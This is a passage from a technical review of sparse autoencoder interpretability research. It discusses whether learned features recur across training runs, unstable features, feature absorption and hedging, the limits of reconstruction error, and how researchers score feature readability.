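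Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features. A smaller dictionary can be preferable, but its higher agreement doesn't show that the penalty made the remaining features more accurate. The penalty may have removed some real but rare features.

### Do dictionaries with the wrong L0 agree?

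No one seems to have published a measurement of whether SAEs trained at a wrong L0 agree on incorrect features. Existing results suggest arguments on both sides.

Different seeds may well produce the same mixtures at a low L0, since these mixtures follow the correlations in the data. Suppose two runs learn a rare feature with a component of 0.6 from the same common feature. The learned directions are identical, but each has a cosine of 0.8 with the rare feature's true direction.

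On the other hand, Song and colleagues found that agreement falls when L0 is too high or too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a toy SAE with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, it kept many incorrect features. Training may get stuck in wrong solutions like this one, and if there are many of them, different seeds may end in different ones. But a fall in agreement only helps researchers choose between values of L0, and doesn't show that the features that still recur are correct.

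Researchers could test whether features that recur across runs are correct by using synthetic data in which some features often occur together and some have similar directions. They would train SAEs with several seeds at L0 values below, at and above the true one. For each value, they would measure what share of the features found in every run match a true feature. The match should require a high cosine similarity, such as 0.95, because even an equal blend of two features passes 0.7. If the share stays high at every L0, recurrence is good evidence that a feature is correct. If the share falls while the runs still agree, recurrence can't rule out a shared mistake.

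The researchers should also train some SAEs on data with the same true features but different correlations between them. Correct features should still recur, while mixtures should change with the correlations. If this test separates the two on synthetic data, researchers could use it on real language models by training SAEs on different kinds of text, as Peng and colleagues did. Researchers could then trust the features that recur across kinds of text more than those that recur only across seeds.

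## Are features that fail to recur noise, or another description of the same structure?

A feature that fails to recur may be an accident of one run, or it may be part of a correct description that another run expressed with other directions. Training SAEs on different kinds of text doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The question hardly arises for clusterings, because a cluster is just the set of its members. If a cluster from one run has no match in the next, some points have moved, and the analyst can list them. The closest case to an alternative description is when k-means is run with one cluster too many and cuts a round group in half along a different line each time. The two halves together always make up the same group, but which points share a half changes from run to run.

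Two dictionaries, by contrast, can differ in every direction and still describe every point exactly. Suppose a network represents a colour's brightness x and warmth y as a point (x, y) in a plane, where y always lies between −0.75x and 0.75x. One run learns the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1). Another learns (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). A colour at (4, 1) then has two descriptions:

(4, 1) = 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, −1)

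(4, 1) = 5 × (0.8, −0.6) + 4 × (0, 1)

Either pair reconstructs every possible colour without negative coefficients. The highest cosine between directions from different pairs is 0.6, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. Yet both pairs span the same plane, meaning their weighted sums cover the same points.

### Features that nearly always return, and features that almost never do

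Gerasimov and colleagues also used the 96 TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2 for their pooling experiment to estimate how often each feature recurs. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The runs used the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

On average, features reappeared with a probability of about 0.75, but few were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Roughly half of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. In an earlier layer, 22% were unstable.

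As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data may not make different runs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features converge as data grow, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features.

The type of SAE made more difference. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 62 active features per token, only 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token. But the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (0.833 versus 0.892).

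Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to spelling. Among features whose descriptions predicted their activity fairly well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. For example, one unstable feature was active on words starting with "wr", and one stable feature was active on "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

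A feature for words starting with "wr" responds to something definite, so it isn't noise in the ordinary sense. But a description that scores well is weak evidence that the feature matters, because features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also score well, as they did for Heap and colleagues' random transformers.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the features matter by setting random selections of them to zero. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable features barely lowered explained variance and slightly worsened the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. They conclude that stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

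### A region that returns although its features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues then examined whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same region of the activation space. They first measured how many dimensions the directions spread over, using the effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

The singular values of a set of directions measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes, and pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. A set that extends equally along r axes has an effective rank of r. The effective rank of unstable features was 0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 0.80 for equally large sets of stable features.

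Next, they took the main axes of one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay in the subspace those axes span. That subspace contained almost as much of the other runs' unstable features as of its own run's. The unstable features therefore occupied largely the same subspace across runs, even though the individual features changed.

This result needs a demanding baseline. An effective rank of 0.6 means about 460 dimensions, and two random subspaces that each fill 60% of a space already overlap by 60% on average. Some of the remaining agreement may come from the overall shape of the data. Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations would also concentrate along the same main axes in every run, without expressing any shared concept. Korznikov and colleagues used such directions in their frozen decoders, and the same kind of directions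 would make a good baseline here.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data to check that crowding can cause instability. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but the learned features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspaces spanned by those learned features still agreed between runs more than expected by chance. Crowding is therefore a possible cause, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

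The synthetic data had a correct set of features and every SAE run missed part of it, so the runs were not equally good descriptions of the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of what was missed with k-means. They selected points on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other features, which left roughly one of the true features in the plane. Clustering these remainders into 20 groups gave centres closer to the true features than the SAE's directions were. The method requires knowing the number of true features, so it is a diagnostic for synthetic data and cannot yet repair real dictionaries.

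Different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain the 25% either. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and 20 random directions in a plane almost always include one within that angle of any given direction. Many of the learned features must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane.

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also stops applying when directions are crowded. Any three directions in a plane can be combined so that they cancel exactly, so different sparse codes can give the same activation vector, a case the theorem excludes. If real concepts are crowded in this way, the theorem gives no reason to expect runs to agree on them.

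### Concepts that form curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that we should expect features to be unstable when a concept varies continuously. They found that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

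An SAE can describe a curve in two ways. In capture, as Bhalla and colleagues call it, a small, fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the curve, and only their strengths change from point to point. In tiling, each feature is active on one stretch of the curve. Both allow many equally valid versions, since the SAE can use different axes for the subspace or divide the curve at different places. SAEs trained from different starting weights may therefore learn different dictionaries without any of them being wrong.

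On synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, it split each shape among unrelated groups of features. With more, many redundant features were active at every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

The five types of SAE they trained on Llama also showed dilution, since reconstructing a concept took many more features than its subspace had dimensions. When the concept was years, most SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others that reflected the decade. These experiments compared types of SAE rather than seeds, so the link between dilution and instability remains an inference from the geometry.

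Leask and colleagues had already questioned whether single features are the right units, and Bhalla and colleagues propose using groups of features instead. To find groups, they use the Ising model from physics, which assigns a coupling to each pair of features. After accounting for how often each feature is active and for the influence of all the other features, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Features that each cover a different part of a curve should have strongly negative couplings, and features that jointly span the curve's subspace should have positive ones.

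Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with simpler measures in a small test on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The couplings and the probability that one feature is active given that another is both separated the three groups clearly. Cosines between directions did not separate them, which makes sense because features that span a subspace can be perpendicular. Applied to a whole SAE, the method also found a group of features that tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which the team hadn't known about. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that take part in several concepts blur the groups.

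### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important features of a dictionary can be the least reproducible. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

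They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. These values make a single direction, the first principal component, account for 97% of the variance in the GPT-2 layer they studied and 99.9% in that of Qwen-2.5-7B. One feature along this direction, v, would be enough to reconstruct it. But two features that lean to either side can do so too:

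d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. Giving both features the coefficient a/(2 cos θ) reconstructs a component of size a along v, because their parts along u cancel. Another run can replace u with a different direction perpendicular to v. If that direction is also perpendicular to u and cos θ is 0.1, the features of the two runs have a cosine of only 0.01, although both runs reconstruct v perfectly.

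Cancellation also makes such features look important. With cos θ = 0.1, each coefficient is 5a. Removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 25a², because nothing cancels the other's large sideways part. In real SAEs, the dominant direction is shared among 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the live features. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, one feature at a time. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in four models, even though it did not affect the reconstruction of v.

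The TopK rule limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so it doesn't discourage leaning features. An L1 penalty does, because the leaning pair's coefficients add up to a/cos θ, which in this example is ten times what a feature aligned with v would need. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

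The penalty didn't simply replace the partly aligned features with one aligned feature, since their number rose from 65 to about 1,300 and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But most of them now recurred, so the penalty seems to lead different runs to the same partly aligned features. This may help explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found so few unstable features in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

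Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction, v, from each activation before training the SAE, then adding that component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another remedy takes less compute because it keeps the existing SAE and drops every feature with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to v from the ranking. With this remedy, 77.5–96% of the top 50 recurred.

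The corrected rankings were also more useful in one test. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and changed their values to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, dropping the aligned features from the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9%. The rate rose only to 9.0% on GPT-2 and 4.2% on Qwen.

Across whole dictionaries, however, the share of recurring features stayed between 44% and 68% after the dominant direction was removed. That direction explains why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not most of the disagreement between runs.

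The same direction distorts explained variance. Suppose v accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that part almost perfectly. The unexplained share of everything else is then

(1 − explained variance) / (1 − w)

The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Among published dictionaries, the unexplained share outside that direction was typically about twice the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 2% to 5% higher for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI had normalised each activation vector before training, which greatly reduces this difference.

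### Do stable features still carry most of the signal?

Delisle and Tan's result limits Gerasimov and colleagues' conclusion but does not overturn it. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random, so their selections would contain few of the 1% that rebuild a dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also found that, across all features, more important ones recur slightly more often, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. In GPT-2, 47% of the whole dictionary recurred, compared with only 5.5% of the 50 most important features but 60% of the top 300.

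The two teams probably also prepared their data differently. Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 SAEs explained 89.2% of the variance, while Delisle and Tan's explained more than 99% in a neighbouring layer. This suggests that the dominant direction had much less weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' measurements.

The method of removal also matters, because setting a coefficient to zero breaks the cancellation completely. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active coefficient with another positive value from the same feature. When they ranked features this way, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In the two Gemma models they studied, where the dominant direction accounts for only 70% to 78% of the variance, 87% to 92% of the top 50 recurred even when coefficients were set to zero.

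Stable features therefore seem to carry most of the signal in typical parts of a dictionary. But a researcher who selects the few features whose removal does the most damage may pick those most specific to one seed.

These leaning features are partly another description of the same structure and partly noise. Their components along v belong to structure that every run reconstructs, while the rest of each feature is largely arbitrary. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by the features most aligned with v, on a scale where 1 means that they coincide. In both models, the overlap between runs was above chance but well below 1. It was 0.68 in GPT-2, with 0.59 expected by chance, and 0.36 in Qwen, with 0.04 expected by chance.

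### Similar effects from different features

Even if neither features nor subspaces recur, their effects on the network might. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report such a case in *PHYSSAE*. They trained small neural networks to solve six physical equations, including one for heat flow, and then trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network. Matched features had an average cosine of only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% had a cosine above 0.7. By comparison, a feature's nearest match among 512 random directions in the same 128-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.27. The poor agreement is unsurprising because 77 to 141 features were active at once, and sparsity hardly restricts the solution when that many features can combine to form a 128-dimensional vector.

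Each network computes a quantity, such as temperature, at every place and time in its domain. Patil and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the resulting change. This share averaged 17% to 48% for SAE features and 41% to 75% for principal components. They conclude that this causal localisation is stable even though the features are not, and that it is a property of the physics network, not of any one SAE.

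The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Patil and colleagues measured stability between physics networks with different seeds, not between SAEs trained on the same network. They give a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table shows 0.11 to 0.33.

The measure is also less causal than it sounds. The networks' last step is linear, so removing a feature changes the output at each point in proportion to the feature's activation there. Localisation therefore depends only on how the activation is spread over the domain. A sparsity penalty could make that spread similar in every run even if the features differed. For example, two features could each affect a different fifth of the domain.

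A stronger test directly compares the effects of matched features, as Li did on image models. To check this test, Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but changed which encoder went with which direction. Every feature then had a perfect match by direction, but no pair passed the test.

### What to compare between runs

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of activation are independent. Even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

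They also show how both relate to effects. If the rest of the network is linear and turns a direction d into Jd, then

similarity of effects = similarity of activations × cos(Jd, Jd′)

Features that are never active together therefore can't have similar effects. Perpendicular directions can, if the later layers turn them into the same output.

To compare groups of features, Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one matching with optimal transport, which lets a feature divide its weight among several counterparts. Suppose a "mammal" feature in one run corresponds to separate features for land and sea mammals in another, with 64% and 36% of its squared activation. Its activation similarity is 0.8 with the land feature and 0.6 with the sea feature, the square roots of these shares. One-to-one matching would pair the mammal feature with the land feature and leave the sea feature without its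 true counterpart. Optimal transport can assign 64% of the mammal feature's weight to the land feature and 36% to the sea feature, although in a full dictionary other features compete for the same weight. A feature's weight is its average squared activation, so features that reconstruct a dominant direction could dominate the comparison unless researchers remove that direction first.

Each kind of agreement supports a different claim:

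| What recurs | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | Another run would probably learn this direction | Whether it is active on the same inputs |
| A direction and its activations | Both runs detect the same pattern | Whether removing it has the same effect |
| A group of features | Both runs represent the same concept | Which members, if any, are meaningful alone |
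| A subspace, beyond chance | Both runs describe the same region of the activations | Which concepts the region contains |
| An effect on the output | An edit made with one SAE also works with another | Whether the network treats the feature as a unit |

Two dictionaries can share a subspace even when removing their features has different effects. Both pairs of directions for colours span the same plane, but removing a feature from the first pair turns (4, 1) into (0, −2) or (4, 3), and removing one from the second turns it into (0, 4) or (4, −3). No removal in one dictionary gives the same result as a removal in the other. A researcher who shows that the plane recurs can say where the network represents colour, but needs to compare effects before claiming that a particular feature controls it.

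## Does better reconstruction mean better features?

Comparing the effects of features takes many extra runs of the network, so researchers more often judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error at a given L0, which training already provides. They plot error against L0 for several types of SAE and consider the type with the lowest curve the best. Analysts similarly use J to choose among k-means runs. They can't use it to choose K, but at a fixed K it is usually a good guide. If the data form K compact, well-separated groups of similar size, the correct clustering has the lowest J, and a run with a higher J has probably merged two groups and split a third.

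### When J misleads at a fixed K

J becomes unreliable when the groups differ greatly in size or aren't round. Suppose 90% of the points lie evenly between 0 and 10, and the other 10% between 12 and 13. With K = 2, the correct clustering has an average squared distance of 7.5. Cutting the large group at 6 and joining its upper part to the small group lowers this to 3.7. For the two parallel rows of points on which the silhouette and the weakest link gave conflicting results, clustering by row gives an average of 833, while cutting both rows in half gives about 211.

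Overlap causes a milder error. If two equally large bell-shaped groups have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, k-means puts the centres at −1.17 and 1.17, because it assigns each point to the nearer centre even when the point came from the other group. With means of −3 and 3, the groups barely overlap, and the centres are off by less than 0.001.

In all these cases the data violate an assumption behind k-means, and the problem shrinks as the groups become rounder, more equal or further apart. But a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one even when the data are exact sparse sums of perpendicular directions, which should be the easiest case for an SAE.

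### The coloured shapes scored by the loss

The two natural dictionaries for the coloured shapes compare as follows:

| | Combination dictionary | Attribute dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of coefficients (L1), with directions of length one | 1.41 | 2 |
| Features needed for 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| Features needed for 10 colours and 10 shapes | 100 | 20 |

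Neither dictionary has any reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. The combination dictionary therefore has the lower loss at every positive λ, even if colour and shape vary independently. With ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 100 features instead of 20, but the loss doesn't penalise the number of features in the dictionary.

A dictionary of width 20 is too small to have a feature for each combination. If two features can be active at once, the attribute dictionary reconstructs all 100 kinds of item perfectly. If only one can be active, it captures either the colour or the shape and leaves a squared error of 1 on every item. A mixed dictionary lowers the error to 0.8 by using two features for each colour, each of which adds a little of five of the shapes to the colour's direction. Fixing width and L0 therefore prevents a wrong dictionary from reconstructing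 better than the correct one only if both values are suitable, and nobody knows which values are suitable for a language model.

### Absorption

Feature absorption follows from the same arithmetic. If the "pig" feature also includes the mammal direction, the SAE needs one active feature instead of two on text about pigs, and its reconstruction is just as good.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with four perpendicular features and an SAE of width four, trained with an L1 penalty. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE learned them correctly. When feature 1 could be active only together with feature 0, the SAE's version of feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was on, and its version of feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two. For these two features, absorption lowers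 the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 norm from 0.30 to 0.27, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Absorption doesn't require a dictionary that is too wide, since the SAE's width here matched the number of features.

One of the public Gemma Scope SAEs has a feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another feature, for the word "short", has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the first feature is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed features one at a time, removing the "short" feature did by far the most damage to the model's ability to name the first letter. The damage disappeared when they first took the S component out of the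 feature's direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has clearly taken over.

### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower doesn't solve the problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features mixes parts of the missing features into the ones it has, an effect they call hedging.

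The simplest case is an SAE with one feature and data with two perpendicular ones, where the second is active only when the first is. Suppose the first is active alone on 30% of inputs and both are active on 10%. If the SAE learns the first feature exactly, its expected squared error is 0.10, because it misses the second feature on the 10% of inputs where both are active. Tilting the learned direction until it has a cosine of 0.29 with the second feature lowers the error to 0.07, because reconstruction gets slightly worse on the 30% and much better on the 10%. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the tilted feature is active on the same inputs.

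The SAE can also mix two features that are correlated without a strict hierarchy. It adds a negative amount of the missing feature if the correlation is negative and a positive amount if it is positive, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent mixing when the positive correlation is weak. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the first one correctly, and its constant offset, b_dec, included the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, which was that feature's average activity.

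| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation needed between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Which of the two the dictionary has room for | Both | Only one |
| Result | The general feature misses some cases | The learned direction contains part of the missing feature |
| Gets worse as width | Grows | Shrinks |

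To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature contained parts of the new ones, its direction should move away from them. They compared how far the old directions moved along the new ones with how far they moved along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was most severe at 4,096 and below, but it was still present at the largest width.

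Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption, and narrowing it has the opposite effects. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off because the small dictionaries nested inside them hedge more.

### A correct dictionary with a higher error

Setting L0 too low has an effect similar to making the SAE too narrow. In the experiment with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs at an L0 of 5. One learned its features by training, and they built the other from the true features, changing only the number that could be active. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), even though each of its features was a mixture of true features.

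The trained SAE had lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary at every L0 tested below the true value of 11. Researchers comparing the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary throughout that range.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing also explains why some attempts to steer models with SAE features have worked poorly. If a feature is a mixture, adding it to a model's activations strengthens several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. If the mixture contains a negative amount of some concept, the result may not correspond to any concept.

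### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first theorem states that if two perpendicular features sometimes occur together and an SAE can activate only one at a time, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In their example, feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. With the correct directions, the expected error is 0.4. Replacing the first direction with a 60:40 mixture of the two lowers it to 0.154.

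The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and any limit K on how many can be active. Suppose the SAE starts with the correct directions, and direction i tilts slightly towards feature j:

dᵢ = (fᵢ + ε fⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

The tilt helps on inputs where both features are present, at strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but only i is among the K selected. The squared error from these two features then changes from mⱼ² to

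(mⱼ − ε mᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

With both strengths at 1 and ε at 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80. The tilt adds an error of about 0.01 on inputs where feature j is absent and about 0.02 where both features are selected. For small tilts, the benefit is proportional to ε and the harm to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the expected error no matter how rarely feature j is present but not selected, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

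The theorems assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and that the SAE has no constant offset. Under these assumptions, mixing features reduces reconstruction error as long as the features sometimes occur together. In the experiments, however, the SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed in negative amounts of negatively correlated ones, which the second theorem doesn't predict. The offset probably explains the difference. Once the offset supplies the average amount of a missing feature, as in the hedging experiment with independent features, another feature can reduce the error further only if its activity carries information about the missing one.

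The second theorem holds whenever some input has more than K active features, so it applies more widely than its usual summary, "when L0 is too low", suggests. A TopK SAE uses the same K for every input, so even if K equals the true average number of active features, inputs with more than that still lose some. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly used BatchTopK SAEs, which can activate different numbers of features on different inputs.

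### The same error with very different features

Korznikov and colleagues set both width and L0 to the true values and still found poor features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and generated data in which each was active independently, with 20 active on average. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

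With unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%.

The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all common ones, which is how so few could explain so much of the variance. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. Explained variance weights each feature in proportion to how often it is active, so missing thousands of rare features barely lowers it. That loss is acceptable for compressing the data but not for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour.

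An explained variance of 71% is not especially high, since the same team's fully trained SAEs reached 85% on Gemma. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many features an SAE could miss while reconstructing the data almost perfectly.

When all features occurred equally often, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter sparsity limit on each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

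### Rankings on real models

The true features of a language model are unknown, but benchmarks can show whether dictionaries with lower reconstruction error do better at other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues observe that researchers have mainly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Their wider set of tests revealed trade-offs that comparing SAEs only on reconstruction and sparsity had hidden. For example, Matryoshka SAEs did better on most of the tests than SAE types with lower reconstruction error.

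One could respond that squared error is the wrong measure, since a small error in the activations can have a large effect on the model's predictions. End-to-end training instead adjusts the SAE to keep those predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained this way had prediction losses similar to those of the alternatives but did notably worse on several of the benchmark's tests, including absorption, changing facts about a city, and two tests that involve removing features.

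Chanin, who found the two removal tests unreliable, didn't audit the absorption test, because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality. The absorption result is still relevant here because good reconstruction can hide absorption. It suggests that matching the model's behaviour, like matching its activations, doesn't guarantee good features.

The same study tried brief fine-tuning to bring the model's predictions closer to the original. This improved probing and fact editing for ReLU SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and mixed, and scores improved on the removal tests but worsened on fact editing and unlearning.

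### A precedent from topic models

Researchers who study large collections of text faced this problem earlier, with topic models. A topic model describes each topic as a list of words with probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics, so several topics can be present at once, as with SAE features. They usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of documents it wasn't trained on.

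Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether models with a higher likelihood also had topics that made more sense to people. In their word intrusion task, people saw the five most probable words of a topic and one word from elsewhere, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If a topic's words have little in common, people can only guess. In a second task, people saw the beginning of a document with its three main topics and one unrelated topic, and had to pick the unrelated one.

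The team fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. Eight paid workers completed each task. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was usually the best at predicting unseen words, but people did worst on its topics. Across all the models, those that predicted unseen words better tended to agree less with the human judges, and topics became less useful to people as the number of topics grew.

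The correlated model predicted best in five of six comparisons when measured by the average rank it gave to the words that appeared, but in only three of six when measured by likelihood. Chang and colleagues point out that the model's topics are related to one another, so an intruding word may have come from a similar topic. That would make the intruder harder to spot even if the topic itself was coherent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that likelihood doesn't measure coherence than that improving one necessarily harms the other.

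### How researchers score readability

To compute an automated interpretability score, researchers have one language model describe what the passages that activate a feature have in common. A second model, or another copy of the first, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity in new text. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature will be at each word. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is active on the highlighted words.

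A good feature may score poorly because its description is bad. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this by adapting the intruder task. The judge sees four short passages on which the feature is active and one on which only other features are, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing is right 20% of the time. All four active passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so weak and strong activations can be scored separately.

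Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 105 features from SAEs on a small language model and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, but detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48.

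Another test gave a language model five passages that all activated the same feature, one of them at a different strength from the rest, and asked it to find the odd one out. If activation showed only whether a feature was present or absent, the model would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, it was right 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of a feature therefore often differ in meaning.

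Another method from the same paper uses less compute and resembles the silhouette. A small model represents each passage as a vector, with similar texts close together, and the method checks whether passages that activate the feature are more similar to each other than to passages that don't. Some extra training of the small model raised the correlation between the method's scores and the human results from 0.42 to 0.78.

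Unlike Chang and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose didn't compare these scores with reconstruction, so their results don't show whether the SAE with the lowest error has the least readable features.

### Why a readable feature may not be one the network uses

We can't tell from readability which dictionary is correct. A "red square" feature would do perfectly on an intruder test, since all the items that activate it are identical, while a "red" feature might do slightly worse because its items vary in shape.

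These tests also rarely reveal absorption. If the active passages contain "sand", "ship" and "sugar", a judge will easily reject a random passage without an S. The judge would see that the feature misses "short" only if that word happened to appear in the inactive passage. Chanin and colleagues needed a separate first-letter classifier to find such gaps, and researchers can build such a classifier only for a concept they have already thought of.

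Most importantly, a score based on when a feature is active doesn't measure how the network uses the feature. An SAE can learn a clear feature for a pattern that the network passes along without using, which may be why SAEs trained on random transformers scored well. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that such scores are correlational and may miss causal effects. The alternative is to change the feature's activity and check whether its description predicts the change in the model's output. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose tried replacing a model's feature activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, and the results were mostly negative.

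Causal tests don't remove every ambiguity either. Removing the "short" feature changed the model's answer about first letters, so the network used something in that direction. Only a further experiment showed that the absorbed S component, not the rest of the feature, caused the change.

### The case for reconstruction

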